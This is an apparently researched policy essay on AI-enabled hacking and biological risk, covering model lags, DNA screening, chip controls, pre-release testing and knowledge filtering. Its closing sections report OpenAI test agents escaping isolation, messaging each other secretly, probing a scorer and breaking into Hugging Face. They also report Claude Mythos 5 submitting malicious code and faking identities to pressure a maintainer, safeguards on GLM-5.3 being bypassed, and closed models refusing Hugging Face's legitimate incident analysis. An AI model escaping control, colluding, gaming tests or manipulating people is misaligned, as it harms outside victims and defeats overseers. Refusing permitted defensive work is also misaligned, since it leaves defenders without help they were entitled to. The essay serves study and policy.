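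Attackers may also have little need for new flaws while so many old ones remain open. Axios reports that most attacks use known flaws that companies have not patched. Digital Today cites a Google report that attackers used two flaws in AI development tools soon after disclosure, one within 20 hours and the other in under ten. These cases show that slow updates were already dangerous before GLM-5.3, though they do not show that the attackers used AI.

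The small number of known attacks is good evidence against the most alarming forecasts, in which widely available hacking models cause immediate disaster. It is weaker evidence that defenders have won, because attackers may wait months before using a flaw, and victims do not always notice or report attacks.

### Who gets early access?

Anthropic chose its first partners because so many others depend on their software. That made sense with only 50 places, but it doesn't protect software an organisation wrote for itself or systems it has set up badly.

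Access has since widened. Anthropic added 150 organisations, according to *Infosecurity Magazine*. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that in October the company merged Glasswing with its programme for vetted security professionals, creating three levels of access. But an organisation that joins late gets less of the head start. One that received the model in July had less than two months before GLM-5.3 became available to everyone. Anthropic also said in May that it would work with the US and allied governments to add partners, so it is unclear what help defenders in other countries can expect.

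The essay on jyn.dev argues that hospitals and local governments lack the money and staff to install fixes, so access to a model may not be their main problem. It adds that a secure new version of Linux does not help a power company that still runs Windows Server 2012. It proposes public funding for security engineers and deadlines for fixing known flaws. Funding engineers seems a better use of money for such organisations than early access to a stronger model, which would mostly give them a longer list of flaws to fix.

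Some programs have nobody to receive help. Maintainers had not answered 1,452 of Anthropic's reports by November. A few may have fixed the flaw without replying, and others may be behind, but some projects have probably lost their volunteers. Users of those projects will stay exposed until someone takes over the code or the users switch to another program.

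## Does a lead help where attack is easier than defence, as in biology?

A lead of a few months over widely available AI probably does little for biological defences that people can only develop after an attack, such as a vaccine against a new virus. Testing, manufacturing and distribution take most of the time, and a better model can shorten them only so much. Other defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or storing protective masks, work whichever model the attacker used. Few countries could put these defences in place within months either, but they can start long before the danger arrives.

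### Why a better model may not bring a cure in time

Amodei raised his objection about engineered viruses in Anthropic's July 2026 statement, as part of his answer to an open letter from technology companies. The letter suggested that broad access to AI helps defenders more than attackers, and he thought the opposite was at least as likely. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines, as evidence that defence would be much slower than attack.

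Design took up little of the time needed to develop the Covid-19 vaccines. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within days of scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020, but regulators did not authorise the first vaccines until December. A perfect AI designer would have saved a few days out of eleven months. Low-income countries then waited more than two years for adequate coverage, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP expects new vaccines, antibody treatments and protective equipment to take years to develop and distribute even if AI speeds up the research.

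Pilz and colleagues warned that for some toxic agents designed with AI, there may be no cure that can be found quickly. A toxin only has to damage the body in one way, while an antidote has to reach the right tissue in time and stop the damage without harming the patient.

The lead may also be smaller in biology, because some specialised models need little computing power to train. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, a protein-prediction program, took about a thousandth as much computing power to train as GPT-3, released the same year.

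However, physical work slows attackers down too. Making a pathogen requires a laboratory, materials and practical skill. Amodei's worry depends on a model being able to remove much of that difficulty, an assumption that experiments would have to test.

### Novices with AI in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest and longest public trial of this kind. In it, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus. Half the participants, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

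Of the 77 people with AI, four (5.2%) completed the three core tasks. Of the 76 without it, five (6.6%) did.

So few people in either group succeeded that the trial could have missed a real effect of AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they actually saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting that AI had doubled the odds of success. The true success rate with AI could be anywhere from a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate.

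Participants with AI did get further through the work, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In the cell-growing task, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6.

AI helps much more when the work stays on a computer. Zhang (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four tests where the two groups were compared. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

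One explanation for the difference is that AI is better at telling people what to do than at helping them do it. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because a video can show a technique that is hard to put into words. But the models also often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and newer models are likely to make fewer such mistakes.

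Partly for this reason, Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Specialised biology systems already make fewer errors with sequences, people are getting more practice with AI, and future systems may control automated laboratory equipment. But the trial left out finding materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder.

The trial is still a fair guide to what open-weight models could do in early 2026. Participants used models including OpenAI's o3, and by April 2026 an open-weight model that runs on a gaming graphics card matched o3 in overall ability. The trial's models also had their filters off, which made them similar to downloaded models. The largest open-weight models of late 2026 are well beyond o3's level, so the trial is a weaker guide to them.

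Trials like this also give late warning. This one ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, almost six months later. If open-weight models catch up with closed ones in four to seven months, a government that waits for published results may learn what a closed model can do at about the time everyone can download an equally capable one. Developers could avoid most of that delay by running trials before release and sharing early results with health agencies.

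### What an open-weight model will answer

Safeguards may stop a model from giving dangerous information that it could otherwise provide. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 a private set of sensitive biology questions, and it answered more often and in more detail than the American models in the comparison, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI graded whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but did not check whether the answers were correct. The test is therefore good evidence that GLM-5.2 has weaker safeguards than those American models, but it does little to show that GLM-5.2 could help anyone make a weapon.

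Publicly known tricks for getting around refusals often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. But private users can remove the refusals, so CAISI treats its results as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse the model. Lasting protection would require models that lack dangerous knowledge, and some developers are working on training methods that leave it out.

GLM-5.2 was also close to the frontier in general science. On olympiad questions in physics, chemistry and biology, it scored 74.5%, against 79.0% for GPT-5.5, 79.5% for Opus 4.8 and 83.0% for Mythos Preview. Each score has a standard error of about three points, so the gap to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could be due to chance. On ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored only about half as much as GPT-5.5. Olympiad questions are a rough stand-in for laboratory biology, but the scores suggest that defenders should not count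 on a bigger lead in biology than in cybersecurity.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

The reply to Amodei is that much biological defence doesn't require a better model than the attacker's and can begin during the warning period, before the lag starts. For biology, that period had begun by 2025. Toner based her judgement that year partly on an OpenAI safety document that described the company's models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. A government that had started work then would have had about twenty months to prepare by December 2026.

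DNA screening is the clearest example. Companies make DNA to order for laboratories, and someone engineering a dangerous virus almost always needs some. A company that screens its orders checks whether the requested sequence resembles a known threat and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. IFP and its partners compared screening with more than 200 other points at which society could interrupt an attack and found none as promising. The check doesn't depend on how good the customer's AI is, unless AI helps design a sequence that the check misses. IFP considers that a real problem, but a less urgent one than the many companies that don't screen at all.

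The technology for screening is ready, and a willing company could probably start within weeks. Free software exists, and IFP cites a study in which AI cut the cost of checking a customer from $14.04 to $1.18. The obstacle is companies that don't want to screen, because it costs them money and mostly benefits other people. They can also point out that no one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a bioweapon.

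Governments have moved slowly. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that the policy came 15 months late and takes full effect only in October 2027. That is 26 months after the original deadline and eleven months after the policy was issued, which is longer than the lag.

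Privately funded buyers are exempt, though bills in both chambers of Congress could change that. NTI wants binding rules within a year of a law passing, so if Congress passed one early in 2027, the rules might not arrive until early 2028.

Worldwide screening will take longer still. IFP aims for more than 80% of providers to screen by 2030, and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. At those rates, screening would have a 72% chance of stopping a buyer's first order if the buyer chose a provider at random. If only 20% of providers screened, the chance would be 18%, and a determined buyer could try elsewhere. In IFP's own model, which includes deterrence and repeated attempts, patchy screening also achieves almost nothing, and the benefit rises quickly once coverage passes 50% to 60%.

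IFP argues that screening can work without covering every company, provided that attackers cannot tell which ones screen. It compares this to LoJack, a hidden radio tracker for cars, which sharply reduced theft in American cities where fewer than 2% of cars had one. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a professional thief steals many cars. If 2% of cars have trackers, someone who steals 50 has a 64% chance of taking at least one with a tracker, but someone making a pathogen may need only a few orders. That is a good reason not to settle for much less than 80% coverage.

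Current screening coverage is hard to measure, because some providers may screen without advertising it. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known providers have screening that outsiders can identify. Only about 200 companies make the longer, gene-length DNA, and about 70% of those are in the United States, China and the European Union, which makes extending coverage a smaller task. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules may also reach foreign companies that want American customers.

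### Masks, monitoring and medicines

A good mask blocks an airborne virus whether the virus evolved naturally or an AI model designed it. But ALLFED's *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025) cites an analysis which found that disposable masks would not keep indoor workers safe from a disease as contagious as measles and as deadly as the 1918 influenza. People in vital jobs would need better equipment, such as reusable rubber respirators. The Center for Health Security (2025) at Johns Hopkins University points out that one of these can replace hundreds of disposable masks, so a country that stockpiles them depends less on foreign suppliers in a crisis.

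A hospital or power company could buy respirators for its essential staff within months, as long as suppliers have enough. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* proposes at least one for every critical employee. National stockpiles take longer. BlueDot's *Respirator Stockpile Advocacy* estimates that a campaign to get one government to commit to a stockpile would take two to three years, before the government buys anything.

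Disease monitoring can start quickly if the laboratories already exist. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention launched a national programme to test wastewater for COVID-19 in September 2020, about nine months after the first reports of the disease. But a test for one known virus will miss an unfamiliar one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls the American system "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to some kinds of threat, which suggests that more of the same tests will not be enough.

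Medicines take longest to prepare, since a new drug usually takes about ten years to develop. A broad-spectrum antiviral, which would work against many viruses, could in principle be ready before anyone knows which virus to expect. Toner also suggests building spare capacity to manufacture vaccines and treatments, which would help with the slow stages that better AI cannot remove. Six years after the COVID-19 emergency began, Nemer, Yazdanpanah and Grais (2026) wrote that the world still could not guarantee safe and effective tests, treatments and vaccines.

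The table compares the times for these defences with a lag of four to seven months. The times for one company, one employer and wastewater testing are rough estimates.

| Defence | Time needed | Ready within the lag? |
|---|---|---|
| Screening by one willing DNA company | Weeks to months | Yes |
| Screening for federally funded US buyers | 11 months from publication of the policy | No, due October 2027 |
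| Screening by 80% of providers worldwide | Until 2030 | No |
| Respirators for one employer's essential staff | Months | Probably |
| National respirator stockpile | 2 to 3 years, plus time to buy | No |
| Wastewater tests for a known virus | Months, with existing laboratories | Possibly |
| Vaccine against a new virus | About 11 months, then 2 years or more for worldwide coverage | No |
| New broad-spectrum medicine | About 10 years | No |

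Individual organisations could finish some of these defences within the lag, but governments could finish almost none of the national or worldwide ones. A longer lag would help with the American screening policy, which needs less than a year, but even doubling the lag would not be enough for a national stockpile or a new drug, which depend on starting early. Until those are ready, people's safety depends largely on how hard the laboratory work remains for an attacker, and the best public evidence on that comes from models now a year and a half old.

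## Can the spread of dangerous capabilities be slowed?

Governments and developers can probably slow the spread of dangerous capabilities by weeks or months, but no available measure would stop it permanently. Most measures bind only one company or country, and a capability becomes available to everyone as soon as any developer publishes it. If Z.ai had never published the weights of GLM-5.3, defenders would have gained about three months at most, because Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, a stronger hacking model, in November. The burden of delay ranges from a short wait for a new model to government control over what researchers may publish.

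### Fewer chips, less distillation

The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, where most of the leading open-weight models come from. A developer with fewer chips has to wait until better algorithms make up for the missing compute. If a restriction divides a developer's compute by g, and algorithms divide the compute needed for a given capability by r each year, then

extra delay in years = log g / log r

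Action against distillation works in much the same way. Learning from a stronger model's answers saves compute, so a developer who loses access to those answers needs more of it. The table gives the extra delay for the two estimates of algorithmic progress used earlier, sixfold and threefold a year:

| Compute divided by | Delay at sixfold progress | Delay at threefold progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.7 months | 4.4 months |
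| 2 | 4.6 months | 7.6 months |
| 4 | 9.3 months | 15 months |
| 10 | 15 months | 25 months |

If distillation saves a developer three quarters of its compute, which is within Epoch AI's range, stopping it completely would add at least nine months to the lag. If Lambert is right that distillation now mainly gives a model a start in a new field, the first row is probably a better guide.

Actual delays are likely to be shorter, because developers adapt. They can spend more, buy smuggled chips or use domestic ones. Z.ai has said it trained some of its models on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). The lag in hacking skills that AISI measured shrank between 2025 and 2026 while the controls were in force, though it might have shrunk faster without them.

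In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei calls for an end to sales of powerful chips to China and a crackdown on smuggling. His main concern is authoritarian governments, and he expects the controls to help only indirectly against misuse. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want chip controls that also keep terrorists from acquiring dangerous AI. Sellers would need a licence for high-end chips, owners would report every resale, and inspectors would compare the chips in each data centre with the records. A chip could also estimate its location from signal delays and switch off if someone had smuggled it abroad. Such tracking might prevent a terrorist group from training a large model, but a group that can download one has little reason to train its own.

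Closed developers can make distillation harder by banning suspicious accounts or by hiding their models' written-out reasoning, the output most useful to a rival. Hiding the reasoning also deprives honest customers of a way to check the model's work. Governments can also impose penalties, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the Trump administration has considered sanctions against Chinese developers accused of distillation. Any such rule has to distinguish industrial-scale copying from companies' routine use of one model's answers to test or improve another.

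### Testing before release

Amodei also wants compulsory tests for all sufficiently capable models before release, covering cyberattacks, biological attacks and the model's own behaviour. Testing matters most for open-weight models, since nobody can withdraw them after release. However, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that a voluntary White House framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but apparently leaves out open ones.

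If the law required the tests before release, testing alone would delay a model by a few weeks. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release. It published its assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking capabilities 20 days after Z.ai released the weights.

A longer delay depends on what happens when a model fails a safety test. A regulator can demand better safeguards for a closed model, but this does little for an open-weight model because users can remove them. The regulator must instead judge what the open-weight model can do without safeguards, then allow or forbid its publication. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks in its tests, according to The Next Web. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. Testers therefore need special access to closed models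 to compare raw ability.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest one clear limit, an international agreement not to publish the weights of any model as skilled as an expert virologist. A similar limit on models skilled at hacking would be harder to justify, because defenders need the same skill to find flaws in their own software.

GLM-5.2 also shows how a test can miss gains from later training. A regulator who approved it in June would have approved the base model that Z.ai turned into GLM-5.3 two months later. The regulator could set a lower capability limit to account for further training, but would then block some models that never become dangerous.

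Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global and include the Chinese government. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible because China would benefit too. Graham Webster of Stanford University told reporters that Chinese rules currently focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse. The burden on smaller developers could be low, since recent industry proposals would exempt less capable models. Hendrycks and colleagues also want compulsory government tests of safeguards, but they prefer liability to licensing. Under their proposal, a developer would be presumed partly responsible if someone used its model to cause serious harm. This might discourage an American company from publishing a dangerous model, but would have less effect on companies beyond the reach of American courts.

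### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while selected security partners tested the model in controlled settings and Z.ai strengthened its safeguards. The company had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. It planned to offer the most sensitive hacking functions only to verified users. Baptista and Chen of Reuters quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, as saying he knew of no Chinese developer that had previously cited safety publicly as a reason for delaying open weights.

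Defenders had already begun to use the model. Z.ai worked with two Chinese universities and several security companies, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, to search 269 software projects. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that they confirmed 2,436 flaws, more than 1,000 of them medium to high risk, while Axios reports that Z.ai rated over 1,000 as high or critical. Z.ai also started a programme that lets open-source maintainers have their code scanned by a GLM model.

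ifeng's *GLM-5.3* reports that Z.ai published the weights on 28 August. The licence lets people run the model on their own machines, modify it and use it commercially. Organisations must pass a security review only if they have more than $10 billion in annual revenue and want to offer the model to others as a service. Most companies that rent out open-weight models are far smaller, and a criminal can ignore the licence. Restricting certain functions to verified users works only on Z.ai's own servers. Axios reports that the company acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the model after release.

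The extra two weeks were a small gain for defenders, lengthening a lag of four to seven months by about a tenth at most. An organisation that installs each fix on a tenth of its computers a month would protect another 5% of them in that time. The slow organisation described earlier, which needs 22 weeks to find a flaw, fix it and install the fix, would miss a four-month deadline by almost five weeks. Two more weeks would cover less than half of that shortfall.

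The delay also ended before most independent results were public. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September. On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards but failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. A month later, Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). If Z.ai had waited for all three reports, the delay would have been about two and a half months.

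Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, lists many benchmark scores but no results from the two-week review, so outsiders cannot tell whether the partners found anything that led Z.ai to change the model, or what would have made Z.ai wait longer. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that Z.ai's restriction was temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register to use their most capable hacking models and have set no end date for this requirement.

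The delay was still worthwhile because it gave the partners a chance to catch a serious problem while Z.ai could still act on it, and it burdened the company very little. It also set a precedent that other Chinese developers could follow with longer delays.

A much longer delay would also hurt defenders. Z.ai argues that open-source developers and small security teams should have strong defensive tools, and that a few closed developers should not decide who gets them. In July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after the safeguards on American models blocked its requests. Guillermo Rauch, chief executive of the web-hosting company Vercel, expects GLM-5.3's low price to help defenders. Giving vetted defenders a longer period of access while the weights stay private would meet much of this need. But somebody would have to decide who counts as a defender, and small teams in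 other countries could easily be left out.

### Models that never learn the dangerous part

Developers could publish a model on time but leave out the knowledge that makes it dangerous. The simplest method is to remove certain documents, such as those on how to make pathogens more harmful, from the training data. A model trained without them can provide less dangerous information when someone removes its refusals.

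In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove knowledge about biological threats. They then tried to restore that knowledge by training the models on texts related to the subject. The filtered models resisted up to 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models treated with earlier methods, which suppress knowledge after training. Filtering did not noticeably harm the models' other abilities, but they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt or gave them a search tool.

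The retraining in that experiment needs little computing power. A common rule of thumb gives

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹

One modern data-centre chip can do that in less than a day. Collecting 300 million tokens of suitable text is probably harder, and it requires some idea of what to collect. Filtering should therefore delay a novice much longer than a group that includes a trained biologist. This is useful because widely available AI might help novices most.

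Developers can also isolate knowledge instead of leaving it out. During training, they direct everything the model learns about a subject into a separate set of parameters, which they can delete before publishing the rest. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues did this with biology in a small model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring the deleted knowledge took seven times as many training steps as restoring knowledge removed by a standard unlearning method. In principle, one expensive training run could produce a full version for vetted scientists and a safer version for everyone. Amodei cites newer work by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on this kind of training, but says only that there "may be promising methods" for making open-weight models safer.

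Both methods work better for biology than for hacking. Dangerous biology depends partly on specialised facts that a developer can try to find and remove, whereas GLM-5.3 improved at hacking through practice. A developer could leave out the training tasks that reward finding flaws, but someone else could add them later, and a model that understands code well already has most of what hacking requires.

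Neither method can help with models that are already public, because both have to start before or during the original training. They also depend on every leading open-weight developer using them. Developers have some commercial reason not to use them, because the published version would give legitimate virologists less help.

### How far should control go?

The dispute over these measures is usually about nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous capabilities away from certain people. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that governments can deter other states by threatening retaliation, but that terrorists are less predictable, so governments have to limit what terrorists can do. They point out that controls on uranium, chemical ingredients and biological agents have helped make catastrophes rare. They also cite the American programme that helped secure nuclear and chemical materials in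 Russia after the Soviet Union collapsed, in which the two rivals cooperated because neither wanted terrorists to get the materials.

Their proposal is more limited than its critics sometimes suggest. They aim to protect model weights only against terrorists and insiders who might leak them, because they think protection against the most capable states would take years and drive away foreign researchers. They think publishing weights that could help build weapons of mass destruction could be much worse than theft by a rival state. They write that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution", although Toner described their goal as indefinite denial. They want it to give governments time to stockpile protective equipment and strengthen infrastructure, which is close to Toner's adaptation buffer.

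Toner objects that controlling a fixed capability becomes more invasive and less effective as costs fall, which she illustrates with her uranium analogy. Regulators who began by watching a few large companies would eventually have to watch individuals, and would still be more likely to miss someone.

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that nonproliferation would require governments to restrict open-weight models and even customers' access to closed ones. Governments might then control which research people can share, or whether leading researchers may move abroad. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of nonproliferation where they would stop, and call the approach brittle because a cheaper way to train models could defeat it at once. The damage would be greater, they argue, if society had relied on nonproliferation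 and neglected other defences.

Their historical example is encryption. The American government once restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later governments lifted most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The example is a good warning about the drawbacks of control, but encryption mainly protects its users. A model that can guide someone through making a pathogen could do far more direct harm, so the case for restricting it is stronger.

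Kapoor and Narayanan are open to some delay. They regard chip controls as a modest intervention, though a weak way to keep capabilities from the public, and accept that well-run tests before release could give defenders more time. But they think nonproliferation can delay the spread by a few months at most, and want governments to put resilience first. For them, that means helping schools, hospitals and power companies find and fix flaws, paying people who report them, and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

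A few months can be enough for a browser maker to protect its users, but not for a government to build a national mask stockpile. Control is therefore most valuable for capabilities whose defences take longest to build. This seems to me a reason to reserve the strictest rules, such as a ban on publishing weights, for the few capabilities that take years to defend against. For hacking, shorter delays with early access for defenders are a better fit.

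Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience needs many agencies and organisations to act together, and the American government has done little of that so far. Relying on resilience alone is therefore risky, though a longer lag is also of little use if nobody uses it to prepare.

### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

The release of Kimi K3 in July led American officials to consider restricting open-weight models. On 24 July, Microsoft and other companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter opposing restrictions. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies among the signatories, including Nvidia and Amazon. Google and OpenAI signed later.

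According to the letter, closed models are not automatically safe, because attackers can break into them and they can fail in ways outsiders cannot see. If a few companies control all advanced AI, a fault at one of them can affect everyone who depends on it. With open weights, many more researchers can examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. The letter also defends distillation as a normal technique that policymakers should not confuse with theft.

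Anthropic did not sign. Amodei wrote in the company's reply three days later that it had never advocated a ban, and he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses. Such a ban would not lengthen the lag, since the weights would stay online for everyone else.

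He agreed with the letter on competition, customers' control over their own systems, and targeted rules for distillation. But he rejected its claim that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. With biology in mind, he also rejected its claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

The letter is right that open weights make safety research easier. Outsiders can retrain a published model to test whether its safeguards survive, which they cannot do with a closed one. But a better safeguard does not reach copies that people have already downloaded, and an attacker will not install it. Amodei's caution about defence fits the record of 2026 better than the letter's confidence. Mozilla gained a great deal from strong AI, while many volunteer projects could not keep up. Similarly, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI says a ransomware gang can change its tactics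 within a week, faster than a hospital can. According to Donweb's *GLM-5.3*, however, Lambert thinks the lack of serious attacks publicly tied to GLM-5.3 by early October weakens the case for a ban.

Commercial interests are a reason for caution about both documents. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety arguments to protect its closed models from competition. Nvidia sells chips to the companies that run open-weight models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the servers that run them. But Google and OpenAI signed the letter even though they also sell closed models, so a company's business does not fully predict its position.

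## Are the leading models themselves the larger danger?

The best-documented AI-run attack on an outside company in 2026 came from a leading developer's models, and no human had ordered it. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. A defender who had prepared only for widely available AI would have planned for a different attacker. The damage was limited, though, and there are so few leading systems that their developers might be able to contain them directly.

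### How OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the trouble came from an internal research model, about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, that the company never meant to release. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities. Each agent was supposed to work on its own task, without internet access or contact with the others.

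Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the attack came from those 198. The agents looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up. OpenAI later found that during one of the model's training runs, agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and that training had then reinforced this behaviour.

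Two people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research went to OpenAI's offices to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found an unapproved way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents joined even after noting in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

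The agents were trying to pass a test. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected the automatic scorer to check how they had found each answer. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the agents as looking for test solutions. METR later read the agents' messages and reasoning, and concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check how answers were found, so the attack could not have raised the agents' scores.

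The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one, and obtained a limited amount of private data. Willison reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that they gained administrator access to several groups of servers in under 13 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also reproduced part of the attack and copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

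OpenAI was slow to notice. Its agents began leaving messages for each other on 12 May, during training, and an internal team saw some of this activity in late May. But the managers who dealt with a related security incident in early July did not know how significant it was, and testing resumed. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July. OpenAI connected the alert to the break-in on 20 July, nine days after its agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. By then the agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

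### A defender with a weaker model

Hugging Face did not know who was attacking it. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it suspected either a closed model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. These are the two kinds of attacker that a defence against ordinary misuse would expect.

The company's AI-based monitoring had detected the intrusion. Staff then had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to find out what the attackers had done. They first tried leading closed models, but the developers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The filters could not detect that the sender was investigating an attack. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the closed models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

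Hugging Face switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines. It has not said how much time it lost to the refusals, but says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model privately also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company.

GLM-5.2 was less than four weeks old and far behind the frontier in hacking, but it could still help people reconstruct an attack by a model that OpenAI described as even more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence that a defensive AI can be useful without matching the system it defends against. Bengio's requirement that defensive AIs surpass rogue ones looks too strong for this kind of work, since understanding a record of an attack is easier than carrying the attack out.

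The case is much weaker evidence about prevention. The agents had already reached several groups of servers, and Hugging Face had to rebuild the compromised machines. The agents were also looking for information about a test, and an attacker trying to destroy data or stay hidden for months might have been harder to stop.

The refusals also weaken the argument that defenders can use frontier models. A defender needs the best model that will do the job, and in this case that was one anyone could download. Hugging Face advises others to have such a model tested and ready before an attack, but stresses that this is not an argument against safeguards on closed models. Its advice suits a company with its own data-centre chips better than a hospital. Most organisations would find it easier to get approval for unrestricted access in advance. OpenAI gave Hugging Face such access, but only after the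 attack.

### Claude Mythos 5 and a real software project

Less than two weeks later, a similar thing happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI was running seven models on two simulated networks, where each agent had to solve a hacking challenge. AISI had left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, a figure that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also gives. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

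In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but warned that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. A mistake in the instructions for some runs gave the agent the false impression that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. The mistake does not fully explain the behaviour, which also occurred in runs with correct instructions.

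AISI's general network monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and AISI then stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI had given these agents their internet connection, so unlike OpenAI's agents, they had not escaped.

Anthropic has found four more incidents in tests built by an outside partner. Anthropic says the partner told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected Claude to the real internet. A search of past transcripts, including a closer look at 9.2 million of them, found no other cases as serious.

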